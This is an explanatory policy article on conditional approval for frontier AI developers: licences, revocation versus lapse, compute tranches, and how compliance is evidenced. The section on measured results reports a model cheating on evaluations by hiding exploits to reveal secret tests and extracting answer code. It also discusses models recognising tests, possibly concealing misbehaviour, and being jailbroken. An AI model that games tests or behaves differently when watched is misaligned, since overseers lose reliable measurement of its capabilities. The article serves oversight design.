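# Conditional Access to Compute and Deployment for AI Developers: Safety Requirements, Revocation and Clawback

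## What conditional access is and why it is proposed

In AI policy, conditional access allows a developer to train or release a model before meeting every safety requirement, but the developer loses that permission if the requirements stay unmet. A government usually grants the permission, though a cloud company that rents out chips can set similar terms, as can a developer that decides who may use its own model. The arrangement was mostly a proposal until 2026, when the US government withdrew access to models already on the market and then restored it.

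### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a US advocacy group, treats the term as a relative benchmark because the highest level rises as models improve. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues add danger to the definition, describing a frontier model as a highly capable one that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They chose the word "could" because many of the rules they had in mind would apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

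Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Together they complete 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> a second, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Real runs are similar in scale. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

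Regulators have used compute as a stand-in for how dangerous a model will be, because operations are easier to count than danger is to measure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds: the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later repealed, required reports from developers at 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute is a rough stand-in, because better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less of it.

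Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can use the model without repeating the training, which costs far more than running it.

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other companies' software can call the model. It can then filter requests and answers, close accounts, or switch the model off for everybody. If it instead publishes the weights for download, anyone can run and alter the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that downloadable weights allow more open research and testing but give attackers more opportunities, and that researchers know less about how to defend such models.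 The difference is even greater for conditional access, because a company can stop serving a model within hours of an order to do so but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

### The stages at which permission can apply

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the development of a frontier model into acquiring hardware, training and deployment, and a government could require a licence at any of these stages. Developers usually deploy in steps, and may first use a model internally, then open it to selected partners, then to the public. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners before any general launch. It did so at the US government's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

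The boundaries between stages are blurry in practice. Developers use models internally and have paid testers try them well before launch, as Anderljung and colleagues observed. Thieves can also steal a model's weights before launch. A permission that covers only the public launch doesn't address pre-launch use or theft, so several proposals also cover training.

### Conditions before and conditions after

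Contract and property lawyers have long distinguished two basic ways of attaching a requirement to a permission. A condition precedent is a requirement the developer must meet before the permission begins. A condition subsequent applies after the permission begins, and failing to meet it can end the permission.

In a hypothetical case, a model finishes training on 1 March and has to meet one requirement: outside evaluators must find that its safeguards stop it from helping with serious cyberattacks. The evaluators report on 1 September.

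| | Condition precedent | Condition subsequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer may not release the model | The developer releases the model and has six months to pass |
| March to August | Evaluators test a model that has no customers | Evaluators test the model while customers use it |
| 1 September, if the model passes | Release begins | Release continues |
| 1 September, if the model fails | The model stays off the market until it passes | The permission can end, and the developer must then withdraw the model |

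The test and its date are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in who benefits if the evaluators are late or their result is ambiguous. Under the condition precedent, the model stays off the market, so the developer has a strong reason to press for a clear result. Under the condition subsequent, the model stays in use unless the terms end the permission automatically, so the grantor has to press for one.

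*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls regimes of the first type, in which a company must demonstrate safety before a regulator lets it proceed, "approval regulation". It considers requiring approval for training, for releasing weights and for opening API access. Medical regulation already includes regimes of the second type. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) cites accelerated drug approval in the United States and conditional approval in the EU, Singapore and Japan as examples of a wider approach, in which regulators start with lighter restrictions and restore heavier ones if harm appears. A licence can also carry both kinds of condition, such as a security audit before training starts and a monitoring study due six months after release.

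The terms for ending a permission or taking back its benefits are easy to confuse. A suspension is a temporary stop that the grantor can lift. Revocation ends the permission by the grantor's decision. A lapse happens without such a decision, when the permission reaches a set date or event and nobody has renewed it. In one scheme from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), chips would need a time-limited licence for certain uses, so an authority could stop a developer by declining to issue the next one. Reversion returns a right or resource to whoever granted it, as when rented chips go back to the cloud company. Clawback is the broadest word and covers any provision that takes back a benefit the developer has already received, whether access, money or a trained model.

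### Why anyone would grant access first

Much of the case against imposing safety requirements before a model's release concerns missing evidence, because some facts about a model come to light only when many people use it. Anderljung and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying that some of a model's abilities stay hidden until a million people have it. They add that users found that telling a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems, and that one user discovered an odd string of letters that made OpenAI's GPT-3 malfunction years after its release. Customers can also train a model further on their own data or connect it to tools such as search engines, and either may give it abilities that the original tests never covered.

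Laboratory tests have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability may escape notice before deployment. A pass on 1 September is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and even a grantor that requires testing first has reason to keep some conditions in force afterwards.

This argument supports giving some users access before all the evidence is complete. It gives much less support to launching to everyone at once, since Anderljung and colleagues attribute most of the learning to step-by-step release to subsets of users, which a limited preview would also provide. It gives the least support to publishing weights, because anything the grantor then learns comes too late to act on. Amodei is also not a neutral source, because his company makes its money from deployment.

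Safety research is also a good reason to permit training and internal experiments early. To test whether a safeguard withstands attack, researchers need the model it protects and the compute to run it, sometimes many times. A rule that forbids training until the safeguards have been shown to work can end up requiring tests on a model that does not exist. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, listed as a particular concern that it might burden research on reliability and safety and so worsen the problem it was meant to solve. The need for this research has little bearing on whether the developer should be allowed to sell the resulting model.

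Delay also deprives people of a model they would have used for medical or legal help, or for teaching. The wait may be long, because in 2023 the same paper found no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and a condition precedent that depends on a test nobody can yet perform amounts to a ban. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data. They do not recommend a policy, but conditional approval is one natural response, since it lets a government decide provisionally and return to the question when it knows more.

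### The worry about bargaining power

Opponents see the trouble in revisiting the decision after access has been granted. Before the grant, the developer wants something that only the grantor can give, and the grantor can withhold it without acting against anybody. Six months after release, the grantor has to take something away, and the loss would also harm other companies that have built the model into their products. A regulator that could have refused the launch with little opposition now has to answer to the model's users as well as its maker. Bengio and colleagues offer some indirect support for this view, noting that fixing problems after deployment is difficult because it disrupts operations. They were writing about repairs, but a full withdrawal would presumably disrupt more.

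Some of what the developer gained may also be impossible to take back. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. Permission to train has a similar weakness even without a leak, because the developer has the weights once the run is over, and taking away the chips leaves the trained model intact.

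A company that draws a large income from a released model has more to lose from a shutdown than one that has yet to launch, so the threat of withdrawal may worry it more. That depends on whether the company believes the grantor would carry out the threat, and on how much the company would keep if access were withdrawn.

### From a proposed licence to actual withdrawals

Licensing entered the American debate on frontier AI in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024) collects the early calls for it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that his company supported risk assessment before deployment as part of licensing. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that models should come with guarantees of security before deployment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that would depend on developers "maintaining" programmes for risk management,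 testing and incident reporting. The word "maintaining" implies that these duties continue after a licence is granted.

*Frontier AI Regulation* made the continuing duty explicit. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They started from three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. A one-time check handles all three poorly, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested a deployment licence that would be "granted and sustained" if the developer showed compliance with safety standards. In the terms introduced above, the standards would be first a condition precedent and then a condition subsequent. The standards included risk assessment, scrutiny by outside experts,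 safeguards matched to the assessed risk, and reassessment whenever significant new information about the model's capabilities emerged.

The paper also suggested a second licence, for development. To hold it, a company might have to protect its weights against theft and assess the risks before starting a new training run. The paper cited precedents for regulating research, which critics could say is never licensed. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they can fly, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. For enforcement, the paper pointed to finance, where supervisors can revoke a bank's authorisation.

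They hedged the proposal heavily. They wrote that licensing would be warranted only for the highest-risk AI and might burden the developers of 2023 out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that a regulator without enough expertise could be captured by the companies it oversees. They gave little detail on how a licence would be revoked. Their discussion of licensing sets no deadline for correcting a breach and does not specify what happens to a model's weights after its licence ends.

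Later proposals added some detail. Smith compared a single licence, kept through continued compliance, with separate licences for each stage, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggested making access to the most advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off two released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. After the Commerce Department lifted the controls, the company said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process, but objected to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds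 of millions of people.

None of this rested on a licensing statute. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models in mid-October. These events showed that a government could make a developer switch off a released model, but not that the threat of doing so would make a developer meet a safety requirement it would otherwise have left unmet. It remains unclear whether a threat to take back access can still constrain a company that already has the trained model, the customers and the revenue.

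## How the terms of a conditional approval are written

A conditional approval has nine parts: the grant, the requirement, the deadline, the accepted evidence, the decision-maker, the cure period, the penalties, the appeal, and a shutdown plan for users. If the text leaves any of them vague, the two sides will argue about it after the developer has its compute or customers, when delay benefits the developer.

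### From the grant to the shutdown plan

The grant states what the developer may do. It should be specific enough for an inspector to check, such as "may serve the model through an API to at most 200 business customers, and may not publish the weights." Almost nothing would breach a grant that said only "may deploy the model." *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador's 2024 proposal, would list such limits on a "model deployment card" and make any use outside them illegal. A model could then be approved for use by a company's own engineers but not by the public.

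A grant also has to name its holder. Many licensing proposals cover any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this misses dangerous models. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company, for example once its yearly spending on AI research passes a certain level. Conditional approval adds another reason to bind the company, since a developer that missed a requirement on one model could otherwise move its staff and methods to a slightly smaller one.

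The requirement should be exact enough that two honest inspectors would agree on whether the developer had met it. *Certified Safe* cites an aviation rule that emergency lighting must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Few AI requirements are that exact. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed US framework, notes that several of the framework's duties depend on the term "severe risk", which the framework never defines. A government body would develop the missing tests later, together with the companies it would be assessing. US practice in mid-2026 was even vaguer. *What Should Be Done*, an essay on the government's restrictions on new models, says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Threatening to withdraw access can't make a developer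 comply if it has no way of knowing what is required.

A deadline works best as a calendar date. "Six months after release" can lead to a dispute over whether a preview for selected partners counted as a release. The approval should also specify whether, by that date, the test must be booked, the report delivered, or the report accepted by the regulator, because these steps can be weeks apart. It should name the test required as evidence, who runs it, and how much access to the model they get.

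Proposals differ on who decides. *Certified Safe* gives the decision to a board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants the government itself to examine developers and to accredit outside verifiers. In the final phase of ARI's plan, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk, which should make it harder for a developer to seek out a lenient one.

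The cure period gives the developer time to correct a breach, and its length should depend on the breach. Thirty days is reasonable for a late report but far too long for a security flaw that somebody is using to copy the model's weights. The terms must also state whether the developer keeps the benefits of the approval during the cure period, because if it keeps all of them, a 30-day cure period only extends the original deadline by 30 days.

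Penalties usually increase in severity, because a regulator that can only order a shutdown will hesitate to do so over a small breach. They might start with a warning, then move to fines, a freeze on new customers, suspension and finally revocation. A performance bond can provide one of the milder penalties. *Certified Safe* lets the agency fine the developer or suspend or revoke its certificate after an inspection.

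ARI proposes prompt judicial review of emergency orders. It is harder to draft a rule for whether a penalty takes effect during an appeal. Letting developers keep their access until the appeal is decided gives them a reason to appeal every penalty, but suspending access means that a developer that wins its appeal has still lost months of business.

The last part of the terms protects people who did nothing wrong. A hospital or a software company that depends on the model needs notice, time to move to another supplier, and a way to retrieve its data. An orderly shutdown also makes approval easier to withdraw, since it weakens the argument that doing so would hurt too many bystanders.

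### What happens if nobody acts

Regulators miss deadlines. They may lack staff, face an ambiguous report, or want to avoid a fight with a popular company. When they fail to act, a developer keeps its access if the approval lasts until it is revoked, but loses it if the approval lapses unless renewed.

American property law distinguishes between a grant that ends automatically and one that the grantor must act to end. Suppose a landowner gives a town a field for a school. If the deed grants the field "so long as" the town uses it for a school, the town holds a fee simple determinable, and ownership returns to the landowner automatically when that use ends. If the deed instead grants the field outright but adds that the landowner may re-enter and take it back if the use ends, the landowner has a right of re-entry, and the town remains the owner until the landowner exercises it. A landowner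 who tolerates the breach for long enough may lose the right. Courts dislike forfeiture, so when a deed is unclear they tend to choose the reading that leaves the town in possession until the landowner acts. Anyone who wants a permission to lapse automatically should therefore write that it ends on a stated date, rather than that the regulator "may" end it.

The cost of each default can be put in a simple formula. Let *q* be the probability that the developer has failed the requirement, *H* the harm from leaving a non-compliant model in use, and *D* the loss from shutting down a compliant one. If the regulator does nothing, the average cost is *qH* under revocation and (1 − *q*)*D* under lapse. Lapse is therefore the better default when

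*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*.

If one developer in ten fails, *H* must be more than nine times *D*. A requirement that guards against help with biological weapons could plausibly meet that condition, but a requirement to file an annual report would not.

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but the default also affects how people behave, in ways that favour lapse. Under lapse, the developer will chase the evaluators and hand over data early because it loses the permission if nobody acts, whereas under revocation it can be slow without losing the permission.

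Lapse also has dangers. A hostile or disorganised regulator can end a compliant developer's permission by ignoring its paperwork, and the developer may then struggle to find a decision to appeal. Good terms give the developer a right to demand an answer by a certain date. A friendly regulator, on the other hand, can repeatedly extend the permission on its last day. Allowing only one extension, with published reasons, at least makes the leniency visible.

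Neither default physically stops anyone from carrying on. If the town stays in the school building after ownership of the field has returned to the landowner, the landowner still has to go to court to evict the town. Likewise, a developer whose permission has lapsed can unlawfully keep its servers running unless a cloud supplier cuts it off or the chips cannot run without a new permit.

### Certification from training to release

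*Certified Safe* uses one default before release and the other after it. The scheme adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose developer planned to train it with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The developer first tells the agency how much compute it intends to use. It then applies for training authorisation, with a description of the model and its data, a training timeline, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It must also predict what the model will be able to do at several points during training, within a stated margin of error. Training may start once the board has verified all this.

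During monitored training, the developer tests saved copies of the model and compares the results with the capabilities it predicted. If the results fall outside the margin, it must revise the predictions, and it must also strengthen security if the model looks likely to end up much more capable than planned. The board can halt the run, for example if a model a third of the way through training already matches the best in the world and is still improving fast. Developers have reason to predict accurately, because overestimating capability means paying for safeguards they don't need and underestimating it risks a pause.

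While the model trains, the agency and the developer agree on the certification basis, the list of requirements that the finished model must satisfy. Most would come from standard federal rules, with special conditions for unusual features. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32 such conditions. The developer also drafts a plan of experiments to test the model against the requirements. Doing this work during training saves time, but a company may have spent heavily on training before it knows every condition for release.

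To get deployment approval, the developer runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that it has met each requirement. The agency checks the argument and repeats a sample of the tests. If the model falls short of a requirement, the developer can supply more evidence, change the model, or ask for a narrower deployment to which that requirement does not apply. Missing a date in the training schedule may delay the final certificate.

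The developer must wait for the agency to act before releasing the model. After release, the model stays in use unless someone suspends or revokes its certificate, which needs no regular renewal. Salvador justifies this by how quickly frontier AI advances, presumably because newer models soon replace certified ones. This reasoning is weaker for a model that other companies have built into their products and may keep using.

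Salvador grades twelve practical challenges to the scheme and rates five of them "deep", meaning that it cannot succeed without significant further work:

- A developer may deploy a model without approval, either by using a copy in secret inside the company or by substituting a different model for the certified one.
- Nobody can yet write a list of requirements that covers every serious way a model could cause harm.
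- Even with a good list, developers lack reliable experiments to show that a model meets each item.
- A fixed compute threshold decays. Salvador cites a projection that the capabilities of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model, which cost over $150 million to reach in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. Keeping the threshold would then flood the agency with applicants, and raising it would exempt dangerous models.
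- The process takes time in an industry where, in Salvador's estimate, no company's lead lasts more than a year.

Conditional approval would help with the last of these, since the developer can earn money while testing continues, but it would not supply the missing experiments. Setting a deadline for a test that nobody can run leads either to a shutdown the developer could not have avoided or to repeated extensions.

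### Where the requirement should fall

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit AI more intelligent than humans, proposes separate licences for training, compute and applications in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and would have to submit a plan for managing risks, including procedures for shutting the system down. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if their capacity exceeds 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence.

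The training threshold is a total number of operations, while the compute threshold is a rate. A data centre running at the compute threshold would take 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or more than three years, to reach the training threshold. Such a data centre would need only 250 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The compute licence would therefore cover facilities far too small to train a frontier model in a practical time, perhaps to prevent developers from splitting a large run among many of them.

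ControlAI's default would favour the developer in one case, by automatically licensing an application that closely resembled one already licensed and added no significant capability. A board could order a shutdown for breaches. ControlAI's version for governments generally goes further, and would let the regulator revoke licences, delete the AI systems and pursue criminal charges if a developer broke the bans on certain capabilities. Neither version mentions a cure period or an appeal.

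The best argument for setting requirements before training is the risk of theft. Smith warns that a rival country could steal a frontier model trained on a poorly secured computing cluster, and no later condition on deployment would undo that. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to arise while a model is still in training. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes a requirement at release instead, with a regulator able to block any model that fails an independent audit. Developers would then seek approval by producing evidence and have less room to negotiate a weaker standard.

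The argument for a later requirement is that a model's dangers are harder to assess early on. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the nature of dangerous model properties "murky and contested", and note that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training. Smith also describes a compromise in which the developer needs a licence only to deploy, but must show that it trained the model safely and securely. This avoids an early approval, but the regulator could not prevent a theft during training.

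One approval can accommodate both arguments because they concern different requirements. Security requirements should come early, because an auditor can test a data centre's security before any valuable model exists and a security failure may be irreversible. Tests of behaviour require a partly trained model, so they should come after some of the training and before wide release.

### Releasing compute in tranches

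A grantor can follow that order by dividing the compute into tranches, portions that it releases one at a time as the developer meets each requirement. The grantor then seldom has to take compute back, because it can enforce the terms by withholding the next tranche, which is much easier.

AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* would have developers train larger models in steps, sending saved copies to outside evaluators and logging them with a national regulator. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that opposes building superintelligence, describes hardware that meters an allowance of compute and needs new permission once the developer has used it up. If the allowances are small enough, the developer needs new permission almost constantly, and the authority can stop the model by not responding.

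If compute is released in tranches, somebody has to count how much the developer has used, and Ball and Ramakrishnan show that this count can be disputed. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or try a technique that turns out to be useless. Each uses compute, and reasonable people can disagree about whether it belongs in the training total. It is simpler to count every operation on the cluster, whatever its purpose.

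### A worked set of terms

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Northmoor, rents 100,000 chips that together complete 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second. It wants 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total. On 1 January 2027 an agency approves the project on these terms:

1. Northmoor may use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations immediately, a further 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> once it satisfies term 3, and a final 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> once it satisfies term 4. The cloud supplier counts every operation. Northmoor may not train frontier models on any other compute.
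2. Northmoor may serve the model from the second tranche to at most 200 business customers through an API. It may not publish the weights.
3. By 1 March, an auditor chosen by the agency must report that its specialists spent four weeks trying to copy the weights and failed.
4. By 1 June, an evaluator chosen by the agency must report that the model's safeguards withstood a named set of cyberattack tests.
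5. If no passing report exists on the due date, the next tranche stays closed and Northmoor has 30 days to obtain one. It may keep its existing customers during that time but may not add any.
6. If those 30 days end without a passing report, the approval lapses and the agency need not make any decision. The supplier closes the cluster to Northmoor, apart from what it needs to serve existing customers for 14 more days.
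7. If Northmoor gave the auditor or evaluator full access at least eight weeks before the due date and the report is still late, the due date moves by the length of the delay, up to 60 days.
8. The agency may suspend the approval at once if it finds an immediate danger. A tribunal hears appeals against a suspension or a failing report within 10 working days. An appeal does not stop the 30 days.

At full speed, Northmoor would use up the three tranches in about 6, 23 and 58 days. It would finish the first in early January and then pay rent on idle chips until the security report arrived, so it has a reason to book the audit early.

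Northmoor passes the security audit but its safeguards fail the cyberattack tests:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | No passing report exists. The third tranche stays closed, the cure period begins, and Northmoor stops accepting customers. |
| 15 June | Northmoor submits repaired safeguards, and the evaluator starts again. |
| 1 July | The repaired safeguards fail. The approval lapses at the end of the day, and the supplier closes the cluster except for existing customers. |
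| 2 to 15 July | Customers move to other suppliers and retrieve their data. |
| End of 15 July | Northmoor stops serving the model. |

If term 6 said that the agency "may revoke the approval", nothing would change on 2 July. Northmoor's customers would keep their service until an official had prepared an order and somebody had agreed to sign it, and they and Northmoor would lobby against both steps.

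A failure in March would be far less disruptive, because Northmoor would have no customers to move and would have used under 7% of its compute, compared with a third by July. Three equal tranches would have given it two thirds by July, so a grantor that wants leverage should make the last tranche the largest.

That choice creates a gap in the safety evidence. The evaluator tests a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the third tranche then triples that total. The final model may have abilities that the tested model lacked, so term 2 covers only the tested model, and Northmoor would need new approval to deploy the final one.

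Under these terms, Northmoor also keeps the weights it has already trained. The agency could require Northmoor to delete them, as ControlAI's general version would allow, but it would then have to confirm that no copy remained.

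## Showing whether a safety requirement has been met

Northmoor lost its approval because an evaluator reported that its safeguards had failed a set of tests. If the evaluator was wrong, the agency shut down a safe model. If the evaluator had instead wrongly reported a pass, the agency would have given an unsafe project another 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Any term that takes access away therefore needs evidence that someone other than the developer can check. The kind of evidence depends on what the approval requires, which may be an action, such as running a test or securing the weights; a measured result, such as a score below a limit; or a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough.

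### Required actions

Required actions are the easiest to verify. An inspector can read the logs and interview staff to check whether the company ran the test by the due date, provided nobody has altered the logs. For its own training, OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of AI agents' actions in storage that prevents later edits, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

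When a requirement calls for an action, disputes are usually about how well the developer performed it. A company that tests a weakened copy of its model for one afternoon can still claim to have run the test. A requirement to "secure the weights" is harder to judge because it describes a state of affairs. The drafter can break it into specific acts, such as encrypting every copy and having two people approve each transfer. Northmoor's terms instead turned it into a testable result by having specialists spend four weeks trying to copy the weights.

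Even a properly run test may not show whether a model is safe. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and published three estimates of its ability, none of which it considered robust. OpenAI would have met a requirement for outside testing, but a regulator would still not have known how capable the model was.

### Measured results

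A numerical limit depends on choices that the two sides can dispute, even if it looks more exact. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR used the success rates to calculate a "50% time horizon", the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time.

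GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon varied enormously depending on how it scored the cheating attempts. The last column applies an invented rule under which a developer loses access if its model's time horizon exceeds 24 hours.

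| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Keeps access |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Loses access |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure | Loses access |

Specifying in the approval how to score attempts in which the model cheats would prevent an argument afterwards, though each method has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure lets a model stay under a capability limit by cheating more. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. When METR discarded such attempts, it had no data left on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

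The terms also have to cover cases where the limit falls inside the margin of error. Even under METR's standard method, the interval runs from well below 24 hours to well above it. The range can also be wide for models that don't cheat a lot. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A cautious grantor could require the whole range to fall below the limit, which would make the developer bear the uncertainty and give it a reason to pay for more testing.

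METR had no reliable number for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, at which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release. This was a sensible way to reach a judgement, but a company about to lose its compute over a similar judgement could contest much of it.

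A measured result can also change because the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that this is happening more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, and that approval requires a measured rate below 4%. If the model recognises 2% of tests, evaluators measure 4.9% and it fails. If further training raises recognition to 25%, they measure 3.75% and it passes, although its behaviour towards real users hasn't changed.

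To correct the score, a regulator would need to know how often the model recognises tests. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines would have developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress. But developers usually detect this by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

For a similar reason, a very low rate of misbehaviour can be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the testing company Gray Swan was reporting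 by November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gemini's rate is strong evidence of a problem, while Astra's is reassuring if the evaluator has also looked for concealment.

Secret test questions are another source of dispute. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its questions private to keep them out of training data. A developer facing suspension would want to see the questions it failed, since one of them may be faulty. An appeal tribunal could examine the questions in confidence, and the evaluator could stop using any it had to disclose.

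### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A rule that withdrew access after any jailbreak would eventually cut off almost every developer, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making a model fully resistant is probably impossible. A workable rule has to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

One way to test a model's safeguards is to estimate how much it would cost to break them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A regulator could require a minimum cost, but an estimate made in July may be far too high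 by August if somebody publishes the technique.

Anthropic proposed a broader scale in June 2026, in partnership with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a cyber jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
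- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds the scores to place the jailbreak on a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. For any other jailbreak, assessors may raise the level given by the total, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but may never lower it.

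The draft measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw before anyone else could have done so would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure added harm, but it makes a developer's compliance depend partly on its competitors. If they release models with weak safeguards, the developer's own jailbreaks become less severe on the scale. Anthropic had already made a similar argument about the jailbreak report behind the June 2026 order, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

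In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks, similar to the scale security engineers use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The similar criteria suggest some agreement among developers about what to measure. Governments have more reason to worry about who does the scoring, because a company that rates its own jailbreaks can keep a borderline case just below the level that would suspend its access. An approval that used such a scale should name an outside assessor, fix the date of the comparison, and require a new rating when a secret technique becomes public.

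### Safety cases

Some requirements are too broad to check with a single number. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

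Northmoor might claim that its 200 business customers cannot use its model to carry out a serious cyberattack. It would divide that into smaller claims: the safeguards block dangerous requests, monitoring catches what the safeguards miss, and nobody can steal the weights. Test results, response drills and the security audit would support these claims. The argument would also rest on assumptions, for example that customers cannot retrain the model.

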